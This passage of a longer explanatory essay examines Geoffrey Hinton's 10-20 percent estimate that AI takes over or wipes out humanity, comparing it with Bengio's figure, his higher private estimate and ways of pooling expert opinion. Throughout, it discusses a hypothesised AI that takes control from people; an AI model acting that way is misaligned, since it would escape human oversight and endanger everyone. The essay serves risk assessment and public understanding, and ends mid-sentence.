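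### How the same reasons can give 3 percent or 70

Suppose Carol, David and Emma all agree with Hinton that AI will probably become much smarter than people, that it will tend to take control if nothing prevents it, and that human ingenuity may prevent it. To get a number, each of them still has to estimate how probable these things are. The percentages below are invented. Each row assumes that the events in the rows above it have happened, so multiplying a person's three percentages gives that person's estimate of the chance of a takeover.

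| Question | Carol | David | Emma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will people build AI much smarter than themselves within the period? | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| Would it take control if people hadn't made it care about them? | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Will people fail to make it care in time? | 10% | 25% | 82% |
| Chance of a takeover | 3% | 15% | 70% |

All three results are between 1 and 99 percent. David gets the middle of Hinton's range, but nothing in Hinton's arguments favours David's numbers over Carol's or Emma's. In those arguments, Hinton identifies which considerations raise or lower the risk without estimating by how much.

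The last of the three questions matters most here. If David keeps his first two answers, which multiply to 60 percent, his total falls to 6 percent with Carol's answer to the third (10 percent) and rises to 49 percent with Emma's (82 percent). To get a total between 10 and 20 percent, he has to think that people have between a 67 and an 83 percent chance of making AI care about them in time.

That is more confidence than Hinton usually expresses about the research, which he calls a hope. In 2024, speaking only for himself, he gave an estimate of more than 50 percent. Combined with David's first two answers, that estimate implies that people would fail at least 83 percent of the time. Hinton may answer the first two questions differently. He hasn't given his own answers, so nobody can tell which of them brings his figure down to 10 to 20 percent.

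The range may also mislead people about how much he knows. An engineer who measures a beam as 10 to 20 centimetres thick believes the true thickness lies in that interval, but Hinton hasn't measured anything. If nobody has a clue, as he told Keen, a range of 10 percentage points is surprisingly narrow. He probably means that the danger is too large to ignore and that he still expects people to survive. Several other ranges, such as 5 to 30 percent, would also convey that.

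A gut feeling can still be informative. Hinton was right about neural networks when most of his field doubted them. But he told Bartlett that he had been slow to see that AI might get smarter than people and make them irrelevant, which others had recognised 20 years earlier. His experience is a reason to take his view of AI's progress seriously. It helps him less in judging whether governments will act in time or whether a superintelligent system could learn to care.

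### Bengio's figure of 20 percent

Yoshua Bengio arrived at a similar number by a more explicit method. He told the Australian broadcaster ABC in July 2023 that he "got around, like, 20 per cent probability that it turns out catastrophic". ABC reported that his inputs included a 50 percent chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade, and a greater than 50 percent chance that AI, or people using it, would then turn the technology against humanity on a large scale.

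These two inputs multiply to more than 25 percent, because half of 50 percent is already 25. To get 20, Bengio must have included at least one more factor, of less than 80 percent. It could have been the chance that a large-scale attack would succeed, since defenders might have powerful AI too. If his second input was 60 percent, for example, the missing factor would be about 67 percent, because 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.67 is about 0.2. ABC described the two as being among several inputs, so the difference isn't necessarily a mistake. Readers can notice that a factor is missing because they can see some of Bengio's inputs, which they can't do with Hinton's range.

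Bengio's reasons for concern resemble Hinton's. In his June 2023 *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he wrote that superhuman AI might be only a few years away, though it could take decades, and that digital systems have advantages over biological ones. He added that AI could be catastrophically dangerous even if it didn't surpass people at everything, as long as it could manipulate or pay them to act for it.

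Splitting the estimate makes it easier to see where people disagree. LeCun could accept a 50 percent chance that human-level AI arrives within a decade and reject only the second input, because he expects developers to build obedient systems. He and Hinton could then argue about whether AI systems will be obedient instead of comparing 20 percent with 0.01 percent.

A calculation like Bengio's also shows how faster progress should change the total, as it did for Alice. Raising his 50 percent to 90 would turn his 20 into 36. Hinton has also come to expect faster progress. According to 凤凰网, he told Newsnight that he used to think a catastrophe might be 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less. Yet 10 percent still seemed reasonable to him, even for the next decade. Because he gave no calculation like Bengio's, it is unclear whether he had become more hopeful about making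 AI care, which would offset the shorter time, or was repeating a familiar number.

The parts are still guesses, and multiplying them can conceal how uncertain they are. Suppose the chance of human-level AI within a decade could reasonably be anywhere from 30 to 70 percent, the chance of a large-scale attack from 30 to 80, and the chance that the attack succeeds from 50 to 90. Multiplying the lowest values gives 4.5 percent, and multiplying the highest gives about 50. That range is narrower than Hinton's 1 to 99, but it gives no reason to choose 20 percent over the other values in it.

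The result also depends on which steps the estimate is broken into. A person who is reluctant to give any step more than 70 percent will get 17 percent from five steps and 3 percent from ten, even if the extra steps only divide the same story more finely. Bengio's first input covers only a decade, so it leaves out any catastrophe that follows from human-level AI arriving later.

Bengio's 20 percent doesn't independently support Hinton's range either, because it includes the risk from people using AI as a weapon as well as from AI acting on its own. Hinton separated the two when he spoke to Bartlett, and gave 10 to 20 percent as the chance that the AI systems themselves will "wipe us out".

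## How he lowered his own estimate toward his colleagues'

Hinton's reasons for worrying seem to justify a figure above 20 percent, and his own figure was much higher. In June 2024, answering questions at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI systems, he put the risk of "the existential threat" at more than 50 percent (about 38 minutes into the recording, which METR published on 27 June). He said he didn't usually give that figure "because there are other people who think it's less". He thought a plausible figure that "takes into account the opinions of everybody I know" was "sort of 10 to 20%". He added that people had a good chance of surviving but had better think very hard about how.

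*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* quotes the first sentence with a slightly different word order from *Sources for “You have no idea how terrified AI scientists actually are”*, a list of references for a video. Both quotations include "more than 50" and end before the adjustment.

Hinton's wording leaves some doubt about whether other people changed his mind or only how he talked about the risk. He used "I actually think" for the higher number, 50 percent. If he had fully accepted that his colleagues might know better, he would actually think 10 to 20 percent, and would describe 50 percent as what the arguments alone suggested to him. His wording could therefore mean that the public range is partly tact. But he also called that range plausible, which he probably wouldn't have done if he had chosen it just to be polite. He may well hold both views, much as the doctor with the scan might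 still think "that's a tumour" after deciding to tell her patient 30 percent.

In later interviews he seldom gave this explanation. He told Bartlett in 2025 that 10 to 20 percent was "just gut", although a year earlier his own estimate had apparently been more than 50 percent. His private estimate may have fallen since then, or he may have repeated the public range until it felt like his own. Some second-hand evidence suggests that he was gloomier in private. The same list of references includes a 2024 remark, attributed to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that Hinton was tidying up his affairs and believed "we maybe have 4 years left". This is weak evidence because the remark comes from a clip on X and it is unclear from it what would happen after four years.

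Hinton's adjustment from 50 percent to between 10 and 20 percent divided the odds by between four and nine. The rise that newspapers reported in December 2024 would have multiplied them by about 1.6, using the middle of the new range. Even if that rise was real, other people's opinions had changed his estimate much more than a year of progress in AI did.

### How much weight he gave himself

Hinton named no formula for getting from his own estimate to his public range, and he almost certainly didn't use one. Modeling the adjustment requires a pooling rule, which is a fixed way of combining several people's probabilities into one, and a guess at what the other people thought. Suppose, as an illustration, that Hinton's own estimate was exactly 50 percent and everyone else's was 5 percent, the median answer in a large 2023 survey of AI researchers.

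The simplest pooling rule is a weighted average. If Hinton gives his own view a share w of the total weight, the others get the remaining 1 − w, and the result in percent is

50w + 5(1 − w) = 5 + 45w.

This equals 10 when w is 5/45, or about 11 percent, and 20 when w is 15/45, or about 33 percent. Hinton would have been treating his own estimate as one of nine equally reliable opinions at the bottom of the range, and as one of three at the top.

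He surely knows more than eight people with an opinion about AI. If he had weighted his own estimate equally with those of 99 others, he would have arrived at 5.45 percent. So if he used anything like a weighted average, he must have given his own estimate more weight than anyone else's, had only a few people in mind, or known people who were more worried than those in the illustration.

The other common rule averages log-odds. It is the method that gave about 4 percent for LeCun and Yudkowsky, in a form that allows for unequal weights. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Even odds have a logarithm of zero, and anything less likely than not has negative log-odds. The four probabilities in the example convert as follows:

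| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | −1.39 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |
| 5% | 1 to 19 | −2.94 |

Hinton's own view contributes zero, so the pooled log-odds are −2.94 × (1 − w), where w is the weight on his view. A pooled estimate of 10 percent (log-odds of −2.20) requires about 25 percent of the weight on Hinton's view and 75 percent on the others'. An estimate of 20 percent (−1.39) requires 53 percent on his and 47 percent on theirs. Weighting Hinton's view and the others' equally would give about 19 percent, compared with 27.5 percent under the ordinary average.

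The two rules differ because they measure distance differently. In percentage points, 10 is much closer to 5 than to 50, so a weighted average can only reach 10 by giving very little weight to the person who said 50. In log-odds, distance depends on the factor by which the odds change. Going from 5 to 10 percent roughly doubles the odds, which is a quarter of the distance from 5 to 50. Many statisticians like this scale because a piece of evidence multiplies the odds, and so adds the same amount to the log-odds wherever a person started.

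Hinton told METR "more than" 50 percent, and a higher starting point leaves less weight for his own view.

| Hinton's own view | His weight in a weighted average | His weight when averaging log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11 to 33% | 25 to 53% |
| 70% | 8 to 23% | 20 to 41% |
| 90% | 6 to 18% | 15 to 30% |

The assumption about his colleagues' estimate matters just as much. If they all said 10 percent instead of 5, Hinton could reach the bottom of his range only by giving his own estimate no weight. If they said 1 percent, reaching his range by averaging log-odds would mean giving his own estimate between 52 and 70 percent of the weight. His remark at METR could therefore reflect a lot of deference to them or very little.

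### Why a person might adjust

Philosophers have argued since the early 2000s about what people should do when they disagree with an epistemic peer, someone as well informed and as good at judging the question as they are. In his 2007 paper *Epistemology of Disagreement*, David Christensen used the example of friends splitting a restaurant bill. One works out in her head that everybody owes $43. Her friend, who is just as good at arithmetic, gets $45. Neither has any special reason to suspect a mistake. Christensen argued that she should lower her confidence in $43 until she considers the two answers about equally likely, even if she did the sum correctly, because she can't tell just from her own thinking that she did.

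Adam Elga defended a general version, the equal weight view, in *Reflection and Disagreement*, also published in 2007. Roughly, when you find that an adviser disagrees with you, your confidence that you are right should equal the probability you gave beforehand to being right in such a disagreement. Elga argues that favouring yourself leads to an absurd result. Suppose two friends judge a long series of close horse races and never learn the results. If one of them leaned toward her own verdict each time they disagreed, she would gradually collect "evidence" that she was the better judge, and could convince herself that she was.

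Averaging also tends to remove errors, because some people guess too high and others too low. In *Vox Populi*, published in 1907, Francis Galton examined 787 guesses at the weight of an ox at a livestock show. Many were badly wrong, but the middle guess was 1,207 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198 after the butcher had dressed it.

Averaging people's differing probabilities gives a better score than picking one of those people at random would on average, whether or not the event happens. Forecasters are often scored by the square of the gap between their probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. Suppose one person says 50 percent and another says 5. If the event doesn't happen, their scores are 0.25 and 0.0025, which average 0.126, while the averaged forecast of 27.5 percent scores 0.076. If it does happen, their scores are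 0.25 and 0.9025, which average 0.576, while the averaged forecast scores 0.526. The better forecaster still beats the averaged forecast in both cases, so someone who knows who that is should listen to that person instead.

Bengio and LeCun have a similar background to Hinton's and have studied neural networks for nearly as long, yet their estimates of the danger differ by a factor of thousands. At least one of the three has misjudged something badly. Hinton doesn't know who, and he would need a good reason to think it wasn't him.

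In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), Robert Aumann showed that two people who start from the same probabilities and update by Bayes' theorem can't end up with different estimates of the same event if each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows, and so on indefinitely. This holds even if they have different evidence and don't share it. AI researchers have known each other's rough views for years and still differ, so at least one of Aumann's conditions must fail for them. Most likely they started from different assumptions about how hard it is to control a smarter being.

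### Why he might have been right to stay above 50

Thomas Kelly gave the best-known argument against automatic adjustment in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005). Suppose two peers study the same evidence, and one judges it correctly while the other makes a mistake. Kelly denied that the first should move toward the second just because they disagree, since the evidence still supports her view. In a later paper, *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence*, he gave other people's opinions a larger role, counting them as part of a person's evidence alongside the original arguments. He still denied that peers must always settle halfway between their views.

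Kelly's objection works well for an outside observer who already knows who reasoned correctly. Hinton can't know that, since being right and being wrong probably feel much the same to him. But the objection does show a problem with only averaging. If Hinton has a good argument that his colleagues haven't considered, their 5 percent doesn't reflect it, and moving toward their estimate partly discounts it.

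A version of Christensen's restaurant example also supports Hinton. If the friend says that each person owes $450, more than the entire bill, nobody has to split the difference, because that answer must be wrong. Hinton treats LeCun's figure of less than 0.01 percent somewhat similarly, as a claim to knowledge that nobody has. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo uses a stricter cut-off. In a 2023 comment quoted in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, he put the chance of doom at 70 percent and said that people who think it is less than about 20 percent "are being very unreasonable". If Hinton had ignored everyone whose estimate was under 20 percent, averaging the remaining estimates with his own could not have brought him below 20.

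Elga himself doubted that the equal weight view tells people to compromise on large, messy questions. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion and many related moral and factual matters, so Ann doesn't start out regarding Beth as a peer, someone as likely as she is to be right about abortion. Hinton and LeCun similarly disagree about whether companies will build obedient systems and whether experience with earlier technology is a good guide, and each can cite the other's answers as a reason not to defer. But anyone can use this excuse, including someone who is wrong about all of these questions.

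Hinton has to choose whom to count, and the choice can easily decide the result. If he is at 50 percent and four colleagues are at 5 percent, the equally weighted average is 14 percent. Replacing one colleague with LeCun (taken as 0.01 percent) lowers the average to about 13 percent, while replacing one with Yudkowsky (taken as 95 percent) raises it to 32 percent.

| The four others | Ordinary average | Averaging log-odds |
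|---|---|---|
| All at 5% | 14% | 9% |
| Three at 5%, and LeCun | 13% | 3% |
| Three at 5%, and Yudkowsky | 32% | 24% |

Averaging log-odds gives extreme estimates a lot of influence. A single person who says exactly zero brings the result to zero. An ordinary average limits how far one sceptic can lower the result, but a single very worried person can still raise it a lot.

"Everybody I know" isn't a random sample of people who understand AI. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible has little reason to spend years studying it, so specialists in the risk will lean toward worry from the start. People who build AI for a living may lean the other way, because they chose the work and often own shares in their employer. Hinton knows plenty of both, and he didn't tell METR how he allowed for either bias.

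His colleagues may also share their mistakes. Errors cancel in Galton's crowd because one person's misjudgement has little to do with another's. AI researchers read the same papers and see the same systems behave well in the same tests, so if today's systems give a misleading impression of tomorrow's, they will mostly be misled in the same direction. A formula gives the size of the problem. If each person's error has variance σ² (the average of its square, if nobody leans high or low on the whole) and any two people's errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average of n people's errors is

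σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If nine people's errors are uncorrelated, averaging their estimates reduces the variance to a ninth. With a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 0.56 of its original size, which is worse than averaging two independent estimates. Even a thousand people with that correlation would be worth no more than two independent ones. If the errors of Hinton's acquaintances are similarly correlated, he shouldn't treat himself as one voice among nine just because there are eight of them.

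A researcher's estimate of 5 percent is useful to Hinton if the researcher has seen something that distinguishes a safe future from a deadly one, but nearly useless if people in a successful young industry would be relaxed in either case. By Bayes' theorem, to go from 50 percent to 10, Hinton has to believe that the opinions of everybody he knows, taken together, are nine times as likely if AI is going to turn out safe as if it isn't. That is a strong assumption to make about opinions on a technology nobody has built yet, given mostly by people who, like him, are guessing.

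Hinton's record on neural networks gives him some reason to trust his own estimate, but LeCun can claim just as much credit for that success. A better reason is that Hinton no longer answers to an employer, while many of the people he knows still work for AI companies, and pressure from those companies would lower the estimates they give in public.

### Counting the same opinion twice

Averaging estimates that people have already adjusted toward their colleagues' can mislead. Suppose three people privately put the chance at 50, 5 and 5 percent, for an average of 20 percent. After talking to the other two, the first person reports 15 percent, while they still report 5. A journalist who averages the three reports gets about 8.3 percent.

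The journalist has counted the second and third opinions twice, once in those people's own reports and again inside the first person's 15, although nobody has lied or made an arithmetic mistake. The 15 already gives the other two opinions about 78 percent of the weight, so averaging the three reports leaves the first person's private view with 7.4 percent of the weight instead of a third.

Adjusting again makes the problem worse because it counts the friends' opinions twice. If the first person forgets that his 15 percent already includes their opinions and moves toward them again by the same proportion, he gets 7.2 percent, though no one has learned anything new. Hinton would make this mistake if he now treated 10 to 20 percent as his own impression and lowered it because others think the risk is smaller.

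Double counting gives extra weight to people who don't adjust their estimates. If the person at 50 percent stays there while both of his friends move to the group's original average of 20, the journalist's average is 30. LeCun and Yudkowsky show little sign of having moved toward anyone else's estimate, so listing their figures beside Hinton's adjusted one gives them more influence than it gives him.

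Economists have studied an extreme form of the problem, the information cascade, in which people follow those before them and never reveal their own information. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described the theory in a 1992 paper on fads and fashions, and Abhijit Banerjee published a similar model the same year. Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the idea in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). They used two urns, one with two light marbles and one dark, the other with two dark and one light. After one urn was chosen, each participant privately drew a marble from it, put it back, and publicly guessed which urn it was.

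Suppose the first two people draw light marbles and both guess the mostly light urn. The third draws a dark one. Each light marble doubles the odds of the mostly light urn and each dark one halves them, so the odds still favour it by 2 to 1. The third person sensibly makes the same guess as the others, and nobody else learns about the dark marble. The fourth person hears three matching guesses, but only the first two are evidence of what was drawn. Everyone who follows can reason the same way, even if they all draw dark marbles. Anderson and Holt found that cascades formed in most of the rounds where the early guesses allowed one.

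A percentage reveals more about someone's beliefs than a choice between two urns does, so estimates of AI risk are unlikely to produce such a complete cascade. A colleague who moves from 5 to 8 percent after hearing Hinton's estimate still conveys some of their own information. But people do pick up each other's numbers. In a 2023 interview quoted in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, the interviewer offered his own guess of more than 10 and less than 90 percent, and the AI safety researcher Jan Leike replied, "That's probably the range I would give too." Leike may already have believed this, but his answer would be stronger evidence if he hadn't heard a number first. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* also complains that people in Silicon Valley trade such figures "a bit like baseball cards".

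People may also hold back their views for fear of seeming unreasonable. According to 凤凰网, Coxon wrote when he resigned from Anthropic that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully in the media but express fear in private. If Coxon is right, Hinton may have lowered his estimate partly to match people who had already lowered theirs, and they could then cite his 10 to 20 percent as a reason to keep theirs low. But Coxon was arguing against the companies, and he described people's fear rather than their probability estimates, so his account doesn't establish how often people lower their estimates this way.

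### Which number to ask for

Hinton's independent impression, which in 2024 was more than 50 percent, is the better figure to combine with other people's independent impressions. Whoever combines them can then decide how much to trust each person and correct for shared errors. They can't do this with "10 to 20 percent", because Hinton never disclosed whose views he included or how much weight he gave them. The higher figure is also the better one to discuss with him when testing his arguments. If somebody finds a flaw in his reasoning about subgoals, his independent impression should change, but the public range may hardly move.

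Someone who hears only from Hinton is better off with the estimate of 10 to 20 percent, because it allows for the chance that he is wrong, which they can't easily do themselves. For the same reason, presenting "more than 50 percent" as his advice on what the public should believe would be misleading. He told METR that he avoided giving that figure.

Many decisions would be the same with either number. In October 2026 Hinton told the Guardian that he was pointing to a serious risk and wasn't predicting anything specific (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). He added that people told that a bus had a 10 percent chance of crashing "wouldn't get on the bus". A passenger who would refuse at 10 percent doesn't need to know whether the true figure is 50. The difference matters for a measure so costly that it makes sense only if the risk is above, say, 30 percent. A minister considering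 such a measure would reject it on Hinton's public range and accept it on his private estimate, and shouldn't decide on either figure alone.

The minister would also want to know what Hinton assumed about governments when he made the estimate. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* objects to single figures partly because one person may give a high number believing that nobody can prevent a disaster, and another believing that people could prevent it but won't. Averaging the two hides this difference, which matters a great deal to someone with the power to act. If strict regulation would lower Hinton's 50 percent to 10, the estimate is an argument for regulating, but if the figure would stay at 50, the minister needs a different plan.

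## What outcome and what period the figure covers

Since 2024, people have cited the 10 to 20 percent range, or one end of it, as the chance of human extinction, AI takeover, the collapse of society or an unspecified catastrophe. Some gave a period of 10, 20 or 30 years, and others gave none. Often an interviewer suggested the wording and Hinton agreed, or a reporter added it afterwards.

| Date and occasion | Outcome | Period | Number | Whose wording |
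|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024, Financial Times | Humanity wiped out | 20 years | 10% | Hinton's |
| June 2024, METR | "The existential threat" | None | 10–20% | Hinton's |
| December 2024, reports of the Today interview | Extinction | 30 years | 10–20% | Reporters' (the number is Hinton's) |
| April 2025, CBS | Takeover | None | 10–20% | Hinton's |
| June 2025, The Diary of a CEO | AI wipes people out | None | 10–20% | Hinton's |
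| July 2025, AI for Good summit | "Something catastrophic", then the death of everyone | 20 years | 20% | Interviewer's, and Hinton agreed |
| December 2025, CNN | Takeover | None | 10–20% | Interviewer's, and Hinton agreed |
| September 2026, Newsnight | Extinction | Ten years | About 10% | Interviewer's, and Hinton called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" |
| September 2026, reports of Jensen Huang's interview | Societal collapse | None | 10–20% or about 10% | Reporters' |
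| October 2026, report of the Guardian interview | Humanity wiped out | "The coming decades" | 10–20% | Reporter's |

Hinton gave a period himself only in the Financial Times. The 30-year period that made headlines in December 2024 comes from reporters' wording, such as the Irish Examiner's "within the next three decades". Speaking on CBS and to Bartlett, he named an outcome in his own words but gave no date.

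### Extinction, takeover and collapse

On 9 July 2025 the journalist Nicholas Thompson interviewed Hinton by video link at AI for Good, a United Nations summit. Thompson said he believed Hinton had put the risk of "something catastrophic happening to humanity" at about 20 percent in the next 20 years, and asked if that was correct. "More or less, yes," Hinton replied, according to dig.watch's transcript, adding that there was no really good way to estimate such numbers. Thompson then used Hinton's tiger cub analogy to ask whether the tiger had a 20 percent chance of eating its owner in the next 20 years. Hinton said that seemed like a good bet. They agreed that this meant a 20 percent chance that the tiger eats everyone, rather than a certainty that it eats 20 percent of people.

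In less than a minute, the outcome had changed from a catastrophe to human extinction, while the number stayed the same. Both answers can be exactly right only if AI has no chance of causing a catastrophe that leaves survivors. Hinton doesn't believe that, since he also worries about cyberattacks and engineered viruses, which could kill millions of people without killing everyone. His 20 percent for extinction would therefore imply a higher number for catastrophe.

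In a CNN interview on 28 December 2025, the wording also came from the interviewer, Jake Tapper. *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton predicts 2026 will see the technology get even better* (Ma, 2025) covered the interview mainly for its forecast about jobs. Tapper said Hinton had given a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI "takes over the world", and asked if that was a very real fear of his. Hinton said it was, and that many other people in the tech world shared it. Neither man mentioned a period, but Sozai's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton warns AI has ‘progres…* gives the estimate, in the summary above its transcript, as the chance that AI could "eventually" take over, which would cover centuries.

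Accounts of Hinton's estimate began to mention societal collapse in September 2026, when the journalist Ezra Klein asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the estimate. Scribner describes the estimate as a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI causes societal collapse. A Korean newspaper report, 송 (2026), *젠슨 황, AI 종말론 경고한 ‘AI 대부’에 “그런 예측 좀 그만하라”*, also refers to societal collapse but puts the chance at about 10 percent. A society can recover from collapse. A cyberattack that cut off power and payments for a year, for example, might bring down a government without killing everyone or leaving an AI in charge. But extinction would end society, so anyone who gives extinction a 10 to 20 percent chance has to give collapse at least the same chance.

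It is harder to tell whether the figure covers takeover or extinction, because Hinton himself has used the same range for both. He gave it for takeover in April 2025 and for AI wiping people out two months later. Suppose that half of all takeovers would end in extinction, and that AI acting on its own could cause extinction only by taking over. The chance of extinction is then 5 to 10 percent if Hinton's range is for takeover, and the chance of takeover is 20 to 40 percent if his range is for extinction.

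The two statements agree only if nearly every AI takeover would kill everyone, but Hinton has allowed for a benevolent AI that pushes people aside only when its task requires it. He is probably using "take over" and "wipe out" loosely to describe the same fear. On PBS in 2023, he also defined the existential threat as AI taking control, so it is safer to read the range as the chance of a takeover, with the chance of extinction being lower.

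### The Newsnight interview

Hinton appeared on the BBC's Newsnight on 9 September 2026, the day after Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, asked whether he agreed that AI had a more than one-in-ten chance of wiping everyone out in the next ten years. Her question used someone else's estimate, which The News International and Axios attribute to Hubinger and 凤凰网 attributes to Coxon.

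Hinton said the chance was extremely hard to judge because "we've never created beings that may soon be smarter than us". He called 10 percent "not an unreasonable estimate" and 1 percent silly, but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". According to 凤凰网, Derbyshire was taken aback that Hinton broadly agreed.

Hinton sounded more certain that the danger had come closer. The period he had in mind, once 30 to 50 years, had shrunk to perhaps ten or less, and he said other people thought it would be much sooner. He didn't explain what had changed his mind. Asked how it might happen, he mentioned cyberattacks and a deadly virus developed by AI, among "countless other ways it could get rid of us if it wanted to". He expected governments to cooperate eventually, despite their many disagreements, because none wants AI to replace people, but he wasn't sure they would do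 so in time.

Hinton's answer was a weaker commitment than the headlines suggested. Someone can find 5, 10 and 20 percent all "not unreasonable" and still have a different best guess. The News International reported that he told the BBC there was "over a 10% probability" of extinction within ten years. This presents what Derbyshire asked as what Hinton answered, although the same article also quotes his remark that nobody really knows.

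It is also unclear what Hinton had once thought was 30 to 50 years away and now expected within ten. 凤凰网 presents it as a catastrophe. But a year earlier, Hinton had used almost the same numbers for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* (2025), a blog post that excerpts a CNN Business article, reports that he once expected AGI to take 30 to 50 years and now thought "sometime between five and 20 years" was a reasonable bet. He may well have been updating that forecast when he spoke to Derbyshire. If so, the ten-year period for extinction comes only from her question, and he may not have paid much attention to it.

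### The yearly risk behind each number

If Hinton did mean ten years, his 10 percent was a more alarming claim than the same number over 30. One way to compare estimates with different periods is to assume that the risk is the same every year. To survive n years, humanity has to survive each of them, so the yearly chances of survival multiply together. If P is the chance of extinction within n years, the yearly risk r is

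r = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n).

A 10 percent risk over ten years works out to about 1.05 percent a year, because the tenth root of 0.9 is about 0.9895. The last column below gives the total if that yearly risk continued for 30 years.

| Estimate | Yearly risk | Total over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% over 30 years | 0.35% | 10% |
| 10% over 20 years | 0.53% | 15% |
| 20% over 30 years | 0.74% | 20% |
| 10% over 10 years | 1.05% | 27% |
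| 20% over 20 years | 1.11% | 28% |

A headline of "10 percent" could therefore stay the same from December 2024 to September 2026 even though the yearly risk tripled, from 0.35 to 1.05 percent. This comparison uses the bottom of the December range, which was 10 to 20 percent over 30 years. Measured from the top of that range, the yearly risk rose by only about 40 percent.

Hinton's figure can also change when the yearly risk it implies barely does. He gave 20 percent over 20 years at the AI for Good summit and later 10 percent over ten years on Newsnight. If the risk stays constant, 10 percent over ten years becomes 19 percent over 20 years, which makes these two answers the most consistent pair in the table of his statements. A newspaper that compared only the percentages could have wrongly reported that he had become half as worried.

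### Why a constant risk may be the wrong model

The risk Hinton describes probably varies from year to year because AI is still changing, whereas an earthquake is about as likely next year as in 20 years' time. Today's AI systems can't wipe out humanity, so most of any ten-year risk presumably falls in the later years.

The risk might also arise mainly once, when AI first becomes more capable than people, and then pass if the AI turns out to be safe. Similarly, moving an operation with a 10 percent death rate from next year to next month exposes the patient to the danger sooner but doesn't make them more likely to die of it. Hinton's total would then be 10 percent whether superintelligent AI arrived in ten years or 30, and the threefold rise in yearly risk would reflect only the earlier date. An earlier date would still matter, because it leaves less time to prepare.

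The same answer about the next decade fits very different views of the following two. Each of these gives a 10 percent chance of extinction within ten years:

| Pattern of risk | Chance of extinction within 30 years |
|---|---|
| All the danger comes in the first ten years | 10% |
| The risk is constant at 1.05% a year | 27% |
| There is no risk for five years, then 2.1% every year | 41% |

Hinton hasn't said whether he means a one-time risk or a continuing one. His remarks about making AI care about people before it is too late best fit a one-time risk, since people would either have succeeded by then or not. But the risk could continue for as long as people kept building new systems, because a company could build a safe superintelligent AI and a rival could build a dangerous one five years later.

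Hinton's time estimates are also rough. At AI for Good, he admitted that his 2016 forecast, that AI would largely replace radiologists within five years, was wrong "by about a factor of three". If a ten-year estimate were too short by the same factor, the period would be 30 years and the yearly risk would again be 0.35 percent.

Hinton may simply not adjust his number for the period. Someone who says "10 percent" to mean a serious danger will probably say it whether the period is ten years or 30. An interviewer could test this by asking him for both estimates in one interview. If he gave the same number for both, he would be implying that years 11 to 30 add no danger, and he might want to revise one of his answers.

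### Whether the number assumes that superintelligent AI arrives

Hinton's 10 to 20 percent could be the overall chance of an AI takeover, or the chance of one if people build AI much smarter than themselves. As with Alice's 10 and 20 percent, the overall chance is lower because people might not build such AI within the period. The table assumes that less capable AI couldn't take over.

| Chance that people build it in the period | Overall chance, if 10–20% assumes that they build it | Chance if they build it, if 10–20% is the overall chance |
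|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5–10% | 20–40% |
| 75% | 8–15% | 13–27% |
| 95% | 10–19% | 11–21% |

Hinton's wording on CBS suggests that the figure is an overall chance, not one that assumes AI will become much smarter than us. Fortune quotes him asking viewers to consider the possibility that AI systems will "get much smarter than us and then just take control". He then discussed the probability "of that happening", which seems to cover both steps. The tiger cub comparison fits the second reading better, because a cub that lives will certainly grow up, and its owner has to worry only about what it does then.

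The two readings give nearly the same answer if Hinton is almost sure that AI smarter than people is coming. In December 2024 he gave it an even chance of arriving within four to 19 years. If his 10 to 20 percent range assumed its arrival, the overall chance of extinction over roughly 20 years would have been about half as high. The gap between the readings should have narrowed since then, as his expected date came closer. Fortune reported that in June 2026 he called its arrival his guess, but that doesn't show how sure he was.

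Over shorter periods, it matters more whether the figure is an overall chance or assumes that superintelligent AI arrives. Suppose Hinton is 95 percent sure of superintelligent AI within 30 years but only 50 percent sure of it within ten. Over 30 years, the two readings give nearly the same figure. Over ten years, an overall 10 percent means a 20 percent chance of extinction within the decade if the AI arrives in that time. The eventual danger from that AI would be higher still, because a system that arrived in the ninth year would have only a year to do harm before the period ended.

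The meaning of the figure also depends on the kind of AI it refers to. Fortune reports that Hinton told CBS that AGI could arrive in ten years or less. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that in the same interview he was talking about superintelligence, which is far more capable, when he said there was "a good chance it'll be here in 10 years or less". AI that only matches people would be less able to overpower them, although millions of copies working together might do it. So a 15 percent risk after AGI arrives is more pessimistic than a 15 percent risk after superintelligence does, unless one quickly leads to the other.

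### Whether the number already counts safety work

Hinton's estimate could be the chance of extinction if nobody acts on the danger, or the chance after accounting for what people will do about it. PauseAI's early version of his 10 percent applied only if AI went unregulated, but his own explanations suggest that he allows for at least some success in reducing the danger. He told Bartlett that his figure was as low as it was because people are ingenious and still in charge of making these systems.

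Another remark supports the same conclusion. According to an undated summary of a BBC interview on the website Stellar Moments, Hinton said that AI systems that didn't care about us "will probably wipe us out". The source is weak, but the claim fits what he has said elsewhere. If "probably" means at least 50 percent, an overall risk of 10 to 20 percent means the chance that people build such systems is at most 20 to 40 percent. So Hinton must be assuming that people will probably either not build them or make them care about us, unless his estimate is low because he took his colleagues' opinions into account.

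To see how much this could matter, suppose the risk of takeover is 5 percent if governments and companies make a serious effort on safety and 25 percent if they don't, and that either is equally likely. The overall risk is then

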